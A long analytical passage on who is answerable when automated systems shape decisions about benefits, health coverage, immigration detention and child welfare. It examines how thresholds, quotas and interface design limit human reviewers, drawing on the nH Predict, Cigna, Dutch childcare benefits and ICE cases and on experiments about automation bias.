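In the cleaner's case, "the institution" is at least three organisations. The agency that supplies the payroll records knows how often employers file late. The developer knows how the model treats a mismatch, and the benefits office knows the threshold and what caseworkers do with flags. After the payments stop, each can say that its part worked. The agency passed on every record it had, the model flagged mismatches as the contract specified, and the office followed the developer's instructions.

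This is the problem of many hands again, with organisations in place of officials. It gets worse if the developer has adapted a model from another company, which may have trained it on data from yet another. The office may then be unable to find out why the model behaves as it does, even from its own supplier.

*Humans Outside the Loop*, a 2024 article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, argues that contractual limits on liability separate the makers of AI products from the harm, obscure where a problem began and make an injured person less likely to recover any compensation. It proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Some statutes now place duties on developers as well as deployers.

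Because answerability is distinct from liability, the office can answer to the cleaner before anyone settles who was at fault. It should do so because it stopped her payments and she has no dealings with anyone else. It should give her the reasons and repay her. It can then recover the money from the developer if the model ignored a known filing delay, or from the agency if the agency concealed the delay. This spares the cleaner an investigation she could never carry out, and it gives the office a reason to demand test results and audit rights before it signs a contract. A small office may lack the bargaining power to get them. It then cannot show that the model is trustworthy, and under Green's proposal it should not buy the model.

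### Whether approval becomes paperwork

An agency's required report can become a formality. The developer may supply a template, the agency may fill it in, and councillors with forty items on the agenda may approve it without reading it. The councillors would then be doing what the caseworker does when she clicks "confirm", and their approval would make the residents who trust it no safer.

Green answers that the report must contain evidence. An agency can easily write that "staff will exercise professional judgment", but it is harder to explain away an experiment in which caseworkers missed most of the false flags. The agency also carries the burden of proof, so a report without evidence should fail. When courts review federal regulations, they often check whether the agency responded to the public's comments.

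This works only if the evidence is reliable. Boeing misled the regulator reviewing the 737 Max. An office that wants its model approved can choose easy test cases, or give caseworkers an hour for each file when they will have eight minutes in practice. Green calls robust public participation an open challenge and leaves the testing largely to agencies and developers. Someone independent of both should choose the cases and watch the test under the real quota, and the approval should lapse if later monitoring finds that overrides no longer catch errors. The process would still be open to abuse, but it would be much harder to fake than a signature.

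### Whether a fine changes anyone's conduct

If a court fines the benefits office, the money comes from taxpayers and perhaps from the budget for claimants. The manager who set the threshold may have moved to another job, and a profitable developer can treat a fine as a cost of business. Thompson's warning about weakened incentives applies to such fines too.

The *McCain* case shows that punishing an individual can be just as ineffective. The Navy prosecuted the captain and went on buying the system. It later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls because of what daily users said in a fleet survey, not because of the captain's punishment.

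Supporters of institutional responsibility therefore shouldn't rely on fines alone. To answer the objection about fines, they also need named officials and a power to suspend the model. Suspending it until the payroll records are complete would protect the next claimant directly. The written justification can name the official who proposed the model and the one who accepted the test results. If those officials ignored a poor result, an inquiry can blame them for their own decision, even years later. Individuals are then still held responsible, but they are the people who had the power to prevent the harm.

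### Whether anyone can still hear an unusual case

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance when she failed an automated background check. Huq retells her story from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. The check had flagged Taylor by mistake, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Better audits might have reduced the number of such errors, but an audit of thousands of cases would not have got Taylor her housing.

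Software can work as designed and still be wrong about an unusual case. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Designers can't anticipate every such circumstance, but a doctor who knows the patient can correct the estimate.

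The record of a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud supports both sides. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no person took part, and 44 per cent were wrong when a person reviewed them. Removing the reviewers would therefore have harmed many more people. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but that alone would not have been enough.

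Green and Huq both allow human involvement where a decision needs discretion or moral judgment, so the objection applies mainly to a fully automated office. But a right to ask for a human afterwards is a poor substitute. Green points out that the person harmed has to know about the right and have the means to use it, and that the remedy may come too late. The cleaner, for example, could miss her rent while she waits.

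The office could instead let the recipient speak to a caseworker before it stops her payments, and authorize the caseworker to continue them while checking with the employer. The caseworker would answer for how she handled the conversation and the check, and the office would answer for the flag.

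## How much is decided before the reviewer sees the case

The four views disagree partly about facts. Questioning the caseworker first makes sense if she could still change most of what happened to claimants when she opened their files, but it explains little if the model, the threshold and the quota had already fixed most of it. Simple arithmetic can separate these influences in a hypothetical office. Court records, official inquiries and journalism show what reviewers could still do in four real systems.

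### Two thresholds in an invented office

Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. All the figures in this example are invented. Managers can choose between two thresholds. The low one catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims but also flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. The high one catches 60 per cent of the fraudulent claims and flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. Either way, the caseworkers have 70 hours to review all the flags. They never override a correct flag, and they override 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Claimants whose flags are not overridden lose their payments.

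| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 100 | 200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 950 | 190 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 490 |
| Review time per flag | 3.1 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Honest claimants penalised, 20% of wrong flags overridden | 760 | 152 |
| Honest claimants penalised, 10% of wrong flags overridden | 855 | 171 |
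| Honest claimants penalised, no flags overridden | 950 | 190 |

Raising the threshold spares 608 honest people without any caseworker becoming more careful. To get the same result at the low threshold, caseworkers would have to override 798 of the 950 wrong flags, or 84 per cent, with about three minutes for each file. Even if caseworkers at the high threshold confirmed every flag unread, only 190 honest people would lose their payments. Caseworkers at the low threshold would have to catch four in five wrong flags to match that.

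The rules for overriding matter too, though less. Suppose managers at the low-threshold office start requiring a supervisor's approval for each override, and the caseworkers then override only 10 per cent of the wrong flags. Another 95 honest claimants lose their payments, bringing the total to 855. Each of those 95 files records a caseworker's confirmation but not the new rule.

The high threshold may still be the wrong choice, because it misses 100 more frauds than the low one. The low threshold penalises about six more honest people for each additional fraud it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much money the frauds cost and what happens to an honest person whose income stops.

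The example also makes some generous assumptions. A real caseworker who rejects more flags will sometimes let a fraudster through. The override rate probably wouldn't be the same at both thresholds either. Caseworkers at the high threshold have nearly three times as long for each file, so they might find more of the errors, which would widen the gap. But 70 per cent of the flags at the low threshold are wrong, and caseworkers who learned this might become more suspicious of them. Measured override rates vary a good deal between real systems, so 20 per cent is only a working figure.

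Managers could instead keep the low threshold and add review time. Giving each of its 1,350 flags the 8.6 minutes available at the high threshold would take about 193 hours rather than 70. A proper check takes 40 minutes, so caseworkers could do only 105 in 70 hours. Suppose they choose those 105 files at random, get them all right and confirm the rest unread. At the low threshold, they would clear about 74 honest claimants and leave 876 without payments, which is worse than a hurried look at every file. At the high threshold, they would leave about 149 honest claimants without payments.

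### The claims that no reviewer sees

The threshold also determines which claims no one reviews. At the low threshold, 8,650 claims pass without review, including 100 fraudulent ones. At the high threshold, 9,510 pass, including 200 fraudulent ones. Even the best caseworkers cannot catch this fraud, because they never see the claims.

In the benefits office these mistakes favour the claimant, but in other processes they harm the people who are screened out. An employer with 1,000 applicants for a job might use software that ranks them and passes the top 50 to a recruiter. Even if she ignores the ranking, interviews all 50 carefully and chooses the person ranked 50th, the other 950 have been refused without anyone reading their applications.

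Legal scholars call this multi-stage profiling, in which several steps, some automatic and some manual, lead to one result. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) describes five complications it creates for Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which deals with significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Binns and Veale focus on how to interpret that article, but the complications also help to explain how much a reviewer's presence matters.

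An organisation can automate decisions for some people while keeping adequate human input for most, and an average rate of human involvement can hide this. Suppose the benefits office stops payments automatically when a score is above 95 and sends lower flags to a caseworker. The office could truthfully announce that a person reviews most of its decisions, but claimants above 95 would have no reviewer. If people with several employers, such as cleaners, tend to get the highest scores, they would be the ones most affected.

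It is hard to say which step is the decision. Someone who counts only the caseworker's confirmation will conclude that a human decided, while someone who starts with the score may conclude that a machine decided and the human merely failed to intervene.

It is also unclear whether an automated step counts as significant because of what it could do or only because of what it did. A claimant may never learn of a flag if the caseworker clears it, but loses an income if the caseworker confirms it. Judging each step by its results means nobody can tell whether the flag was significant until after the review that was supposed to make it safe.

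Binns and Veale's remaining two complications bear most directly on the reviewer. Automation early in the process can rule out outcomes even when a human has real input later, as when the recruiter cannot hire the applicant ranked fifty-first. Attention to the final step can also distract from the earlier ones. An auditor might watch the recruiter's interviews, find them fair and approve the whole process, though 95 per cent of the applicants had been eliminated before the interviews began.

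The article uses simplified examples based on real systems, so it doesn't show how often these things happen. It does point out that counting overrides, the usual way of checking a review, covers only the flagged claims. To find errors among the rest, an office has to open a random sample of them. Most offices will find this unrewarding, since at the high threshold a sample of 200 unflagged claims would contain about four frauds. But without the sample, the office would never learn what its model misses, and if it retrained the model only on confirmed flags, the model would keep missing the same kinds of fraud.

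### What the reviewer may do with a case

The design of the system limits what the reviewer can do with a case once it arrives. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these designs using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can compute.

One formal model treats the algorithm as an oracle machine, an idealised computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and carry on with the answer. The reviewer is the oracle. The key measure is how many "real queries" the machine makes. A query is real if different answers lead to different sets of possible final outputs; otherwise it is only for show. The reviewer can always press an emergency stop, which ends the computation with no output, but this doesn't by itself make a query real.

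| Class | Formal counterpart | The reviewer's control | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | A total function: the output doesn't depend on the reviewer | Let the machine finish, or stop it | The driver accepts or rejects a single route |
| Endpoint action | A many-one reduction: one real query, whose answer is the output | Determine the result once, at the end | The driver chooses from several routes |
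| Involved interaction | A Turing reduction: more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit | Influence the computation repeatedly as it runs | The driver and the planner settle the destination, timing, stops and type of route together |

A caseworker who can only confirm or reject a flag is a trivial monitor in this scheme. She would have an endpoint action if the system gave her the records and let her choose whether to continue, reduce or stop the payments. In an involved interaction, she might tell the system that this employer files late, have it compare the records again without the missing month, and then answer another question about the cleaner's hours.

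The name "trivial monitoring" understates the caseworker's power. Mathematically, a rejected flag is a computation with no output, but it means the cleaner can pay her rent. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping the machine a crucial safety role. The power to stop it is very useful when doing nothing is safe, but much less useful when doing nothing also causes harm, as when a recruiter can only reject a bad shortlist and so hires nobody.

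The formal class doesn't determine how much control a reviewer has in practice either. Twenty yes-or-no questions during a computation could in theory be replaced by a single choice at the end, from a list of all 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. Nobody could read that list, so two designs with the same mathematical power can give a reviewer very different amounts of control. Chiodo and colleagues also admit that the class of a real system is hard to establish, because a developer might add pointless questions to make a review look busy, or build a system that ignores the answers.

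Each class tends to fail in its own way. A monitor who can only stop the machine is prone to fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She may also lack the courage to halt a process that everyone else wants to finish. An endpoint action depends on one moment, so an unclear screen or a short deadline can ruin it. Long interactions also tire people, and a reviewer may answer many small questions that together barely affect the output.

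Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where the law demands meaningful or effective oversight, since each real query gives the reviewer some idea of what the machine is doing. They argue that this brings an unavoidable trade-off, because more frequent exchanges between the person and the machine make it easier to explain how the result came about but harder to say whose contribution caused an error. A caseworker who confirms a single flag is easy to identify as the person who approved it, but her part in the result is much less clear if she answered a dozen questions while the score rose and fell.

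This drawback may be smaller than they suggest if the system keeps good records. An investigator could rerun the cleaner's claim with one answer changed and see whether the result changed. The test would be imperfect, because the caseworker might also have answered the later questions differently, but it would often show which answer mattered. And being able to name someone easily in the simpler designs isn't much of an advantage if that person had little influence.

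The classification covers people's involvement while a system is in use, but not in its training and development. An office could therefore design a good dialogue between caseworker and model and still set the threshold so low that the caseworker had only three minutes for it. The formal class also does not always describe what happens in practice. Chiodo and colleagues cite the German credit-scoring case SCHUFA as an example of a weak endpoint action that worked as trivial monitoring.

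### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

A reviewer can have full formal authority while the people around her treat the software's number as a deadline, as the American system nH Predict shows. Its owner, naviHealth, manages care after hospital stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to public health insurance for older Americans. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated nH Predict for the health news site STAT in 2023, in a series collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

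A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, including how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million, estimates the length of stay and gives a target discharge date.

The estimate depends on how long earlier patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because their money runs out or their insurance is poor. A model trained on their stays will reflect those departures too, much as the fraud model reflected investigators' past accusations. An estimate close to the average will also be too short for patients sicker than average. naviHealth had published no scientific study of how well the predictions performed.

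Frances Walter was 85, lived alone in Wisconsin, had shattered her left shoulder and was allergic to pain medicine. In 2019 an algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a medical director at naviHealth cited this estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's coverage criteria. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Medical notes from that month showed that she was in extreme pain and could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

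Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to continue her care. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case, citing privacy law.

A defender of individual responsibility could reasonably look first at the medical director. If the director had the notes, the director had evidence that contradicted the denial and was much easier to understand than a fraud score. A prediction of 16.6 days does not prevent a doctor from approving a 17th. The case for looking beyond the director comes mostly from what Ross and Herman learned about naviHealth after UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought it in May 2020.

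### Targets for keeping to the prediction

At naviHealth, case managers assemble the medical records, run the algorithm and either press for more care or recommend a denial. A physician reviewer makes the final decision, but by then the case manager has already shaped the file. Internal documents show how the company measured case managers' work.

In 2022, case managers had a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023, the target became less than 1 per cent. It applied to the total for all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm projected 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays had to be under 101 days.

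An allowance of 1 per cent leaves very little room for a patient who recovers slowly. An association of nursing homes described a patient whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the 13.2-day stay the algorithm predicted. The allowance provides 16 extra days only once for every 1,600 projected days, or about 94 patients with projected stays of 17 days each. The 2023 total included patients who went home early or quickly returned to hospital, and their unused days could offset someone else's long stay. But a case manager could hardly rely on that when deciding whether to ask for an extension.

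Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She said her caseload had made her fall behind. Another case manager usually had 27 patients and in one recent week had 40. Managers also told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected. They asked whether coordinators who repeatedly sought extensions needed retraining.

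Even a case manager who pressed for more care might not persuade the physician. In 2021, employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. According to the internal messages, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

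The company disputes most of what its former employees said about the targets. It told Ross and Herman that it assessed employees on many factors, that a missed target only led supervisors to examine the reasons, and that nobody applied the target to an individual patient's care. The accounts come from a few former staff, most of them anonymous, and one had been dismissed. The written targets are stronger evidence, because the company doesn't deny that they existed. They show that managers gave staff a reason to treat an estimate as a limit, though they don't prove that any particular denial was wrong.

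Several of the former employees thought the algorithm was useful for understanding what a patient might need, but they objected to how managers used it. A more accurate model would not have resolved that objection, because under a target of 1 per cent any estimate becomes something close to a schedule.

### The defence that physicians decide

Since the first article, UnitedHealth has consistently said that its medical directors base adverse coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. A naviHealth spokesperson, quoted in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, said the predictions "are estimates only" and help patients and nursing homes plan for discharge.

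Even if physicians apply Medicare's criteria in every case, it is unclear how much they decide. A doctor may be reviewing a file assembled by a case manager who had a target to meet, on a date the algorithm chose, with the algorithm's estimate in front of her. She makes the decision, but others have already influenced what she reviews, when she reviews it, and what recommendation she sees. The federal agency that runs Medicare seems to have had a similar concern. It told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

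The question is now before a federal court in Minnesota. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, seeking to represent a class of patients. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

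The complaint is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. It alleges that roughly 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Those patients probably had stronger cases than most, so the figure cannot be the error rate for everyone. It does show that many denials a physician had approved were overturned on appeal, but because so few patients appealed, hardly any denials were reviewed a second time.

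In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise when it allegedly used AI. If a physician approved each denial, UnitedHealth can argue that it did. The plaintiffs would then have to show that a physician's approval, given in these conditions, was not the decision the documents promised.

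In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires a good deal of evidence about upstream choices. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on the tool's goals and expected benefits, on whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and on any savings the company projected. It must also identify the people who developed the tool and the members of its internal AI review board, and produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care.

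The company objected that some of these requests rested on the "faulty premise" that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The court left that dispute for later. It also refused some requests, including those for the tool's source code, rules and underlying data, which it did not consider relevant to a breach of contract. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what managers hoped the tool would do without being able to check how it calculates the length of a stay. For their contract claims, the evidence about goals and incentives is probably more useful than the technical material.

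The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurer brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the increase may have come from any of the three.

Nearly three years after the complaint, the court had not decided whether the allegations were true. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group called the central allegation false in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) and noted that nobody had yet been deposed about the facts. The parties had also not filed arguments on whether the case could proceed as a class action. The company asked to add a defence based on the government's approval of its rates, after the plaintiffs suggested that it had obtained those rates through misstatements. The magistrate judge allowed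 this on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

### Denials signed in batches

At naviHealth, staff assembled a file for the physician to read. A lawsuit against Cigna, another large American insurer, alleges that its doctors often did not open a file. The company's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. When they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint alleges that doctors denied these claims in batches, at about one a second.

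The more exact figure in the complaint comes from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of medical review in total. At the three minutes per file available in the invented benefits office, the same claims would have taken some 15,500 hours.

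Cigna has replied that the system speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. That makes a wrong denial less dangerous than it was for Frances Walter, though someone still has to pay the bill. The allegations remain untested. Judge Dale Drozd's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask for class certification and Cigna until 23 December to oppose it.

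If the allegation is right, the doctors had the authority to take a claim out of the batch and read the patient's records, but the company had already set up the workflow so that they would normally approve the whole batch. At 1.2 seconds a claim, a doctor cannot tell which claims should be taken out. Time is also easier to measure than most of the conditions for a real review. We can conclude from the time alone that the doctors weren't reading medical records, without knowing what they were thinking.

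### A flag with no explanation

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to select childcare benefit applications for closer examination. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave each application a risk score and an official then had to review the highest-scoring ones by hand. The official received no information about why the model had given an application its score.

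The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its risk indicators, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. An official looking at a single file could not have seen that the file had been selected for review partly because of the applicant's nationality, and so could not have discounted that factor.

Dutch officials could still request documents, assess them and clear the family. But unlike the caseworker in the benefits office, who knows that two sets of records disagree, they knew only that something had made the file suspicious. They had nothing specific to confirm or rule out, and might go on looking until they found a fault. Because the authority read the law strictly, even a missing signature or an unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year's benefit.

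The wider scandal, in which the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, had other causes too. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents for using a particular childcare agency, without relying on the model to select them, so it is hard to say how many families suffered because of the risk scores. It is much better documented that officials were told nothing about why the model had flagged a case. Before any official reviewed a case, the authority had already chosen to include nationality in the model and to withhold the model's reasons from reviewers.

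### A recommendation that no longer existed

In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed "release" from the recommendations its Risk Classification Assessment software could make. The software scores people ICE has arrested on whether they are likely to abscond and whether they endanger the public, then produces a recommendation on detention for an officer and a supervisor to consider. After the change, it still calculated the scores but could no longer recommend release, even for people with the lowest risk on both.

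The change became part of a class action against ICE's New York office, *Velesaca v. Decker*. According to agency data cited by the plaintiffs, between 2013 and June 2017 the office released about 47 per cent of the people it classified as low risk, and from then until September 2019 it released about 3 per cent. In March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction against what the plaintiffs called the office's no-release policy and required individual assessments.

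Officers could still release people. Before the change, they could release a low-risk person by agreeing with the software. Afterwards, every release meant overriding it. This resembles the supervisor's approval in the benefits office but goes further, because managers there made it more troublesome to disagree with the model, while ICE removed the release recommendation that an officer could have agreed with.

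The software probably doesn't account for the whole fall from 47 to 3 per cent. The Trump administration had ordered stricter enforcement at the start of 2017, and officers who knew what their superiors wanted might have detained more people whatever the software recommended. The edit to the software and the pressure on officers may well have had the same source. A high rate of agreement with the software after 2017 would be poor evidence that officers had judged each person dangerous or likely to flee, since the software could no longer recommend release for anyone.

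## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

How often officers agree with a system doesn't show whether they catch its errors. Officers who nearly always agree may be rubber-stamping its outputs, or the system may usually be right, and officers who often disagree may be overriding correct outputs. To judge their review, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong, and it often doesn't. Experimenters do know, because they choose the errors or have the right answers, so most of the useful evidence comes from experiments, along with one study of a child-welfare hotline.

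### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. Each case has two possible answers, so every override either corrects an error or creates one. Three reviewers each override 50 of the 1,000 outputs, a rate of 5 per cent.

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer who overrides only wrong outputs | 50 | 0 | 0 |
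| Reviewer whose overrides are correct half the time | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reviewer who overrides at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

On average, the random reviewer catches 5 per cent of the errors and overturns 5 per cent of the right answers. She leaves 9.5 per cent of the cases wrong, nearly twice as many as without review. A reviewer improves on the system only if more than half of her overrides are correct.

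The useful figures are how often she overrides the system when it is wrong, *h*, and how often she overrides it when it is right, *f*. If the system errs in a share *e* of cases, the share still wrong after her review is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e*(1 − *h*) is the share of cases in which she misses an error, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the share in which she adds one. Review reduces errors only if *h*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a system that errs 5 per cent of the time, (1 − *e*)/*e* is 19, so she must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. For a system that errs 30 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 2.3 times.

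The relevant error rate is the one among the cases the caseworker sees. At the low threshold in the invented benefits office, 950 of the 1,350 flags were wrong, so even a caseworker who rejected one flag in five at random would do some good, clearing 190 honest claimants and 80 fraudulent ones. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but an office might reasonably accept several missed frauds to avoid stopping one honest person's payments.

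### Physicians with a failing AI

In November 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. In the last block, where the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, the physicians still didn't reliably override the AI. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

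The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians could answer correctly only by disagreeing with it. They must therefore have rejected its answer in more than half of those cases, yet most of them did not report that it had deteriorated. Someone can reject many outputs one at a time without concluding that the system has broken down. An organisation that relies on its reviewers to report such a failure may not learn of it for a long time.

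The first block deserves more worry than it usually gets. The AI was 90 per cent reliable at that stage, so physicians would have been right about 90 per cent of the time if they had accepted every answer. They were right about 81 per cent of the time, so their overrides seem to have added more errors than they removed.

One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, a method called cognitive forcing that researchers often propose as a remedy for automation bias. It did not improve performance, and in the final block this group did worse than the group that saw the AI's answer first, at 52 per cent against 65. With so few participants, part of that gap could be chance. Neely also notes that this was a laboratory test of one diagnostic skill, that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most real systems do.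 The study's researchers call their results initial evidence.

Radiologists showed automation bias more clearly in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

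Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so these differences don't show how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* did compare people's answers with their own unaided ones. Participants interpreted radiographs before any AI feedback and again after seeing all of it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct. When it was incorrect, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. If these effects stayed the same at every error rate, the feedback would raise the group's average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less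 than about three-quarters of the time.

That result is compatible with automation bias, because a radiographer can gain a good deal from an AI and still miss many of its errors. A hospital that wants better diagnoses can compare radiographers who have the AI with those who don't. But if it presents the radiographer as a safeguard, it has to compare the AI's results with and without her review, particularly in cases where the AI is wrong.

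### Reviewers who intervene in the wrong cases

Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the machine. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American students had scored on a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family income group and favourite subject. They could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

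Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 63 per cent of the time, but their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, against 17.4 in the group that could change nothing, a small but statistically significant difference. More worryingly, they adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than the rest (60 per cent against 64 per cent), and made smaller corrections when they did.

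The participants had no good way to tell which recommendations were badly wrong. They saw the same nine facts as the model, and nobody told them how accurate their earlier predictions had been. Nothing on the screen showed when a student had done much better than the profile suggested. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might make better adjustments, but point out that a real reviewer may have less information than the model.

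Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66 per cent of the time, and about 73 per cent of the time when they could adjust the result. Being able to adjust it also made them more confident in the predictions they submitted, although those predictions were less accurate. An organisation could therefore find that adding reviewers makes staff happier to use a system, and mistake this for evidence that the review works.

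The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

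Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" AI that did. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how closely participants followed the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one. Professionals who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

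Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is useful, rather than automation bias. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Their low compliance fits that conclusion, but the advice still changed whom they chose. Human review can stop discrimination only if people reject discriminatory advice more often than fair advice, and these professionals didn't, even though they knew which kind they were getting.

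In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override, which their employers could supply. Recent experience may also affect how people use advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They did not find it among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

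### Call workers who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers at a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect decide which cases to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

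Some of these scores were wrong because a technical fault made certain database queries return zeros, so the tool left out parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the county introduced the tool, excluding those that the law required workers to investigate.

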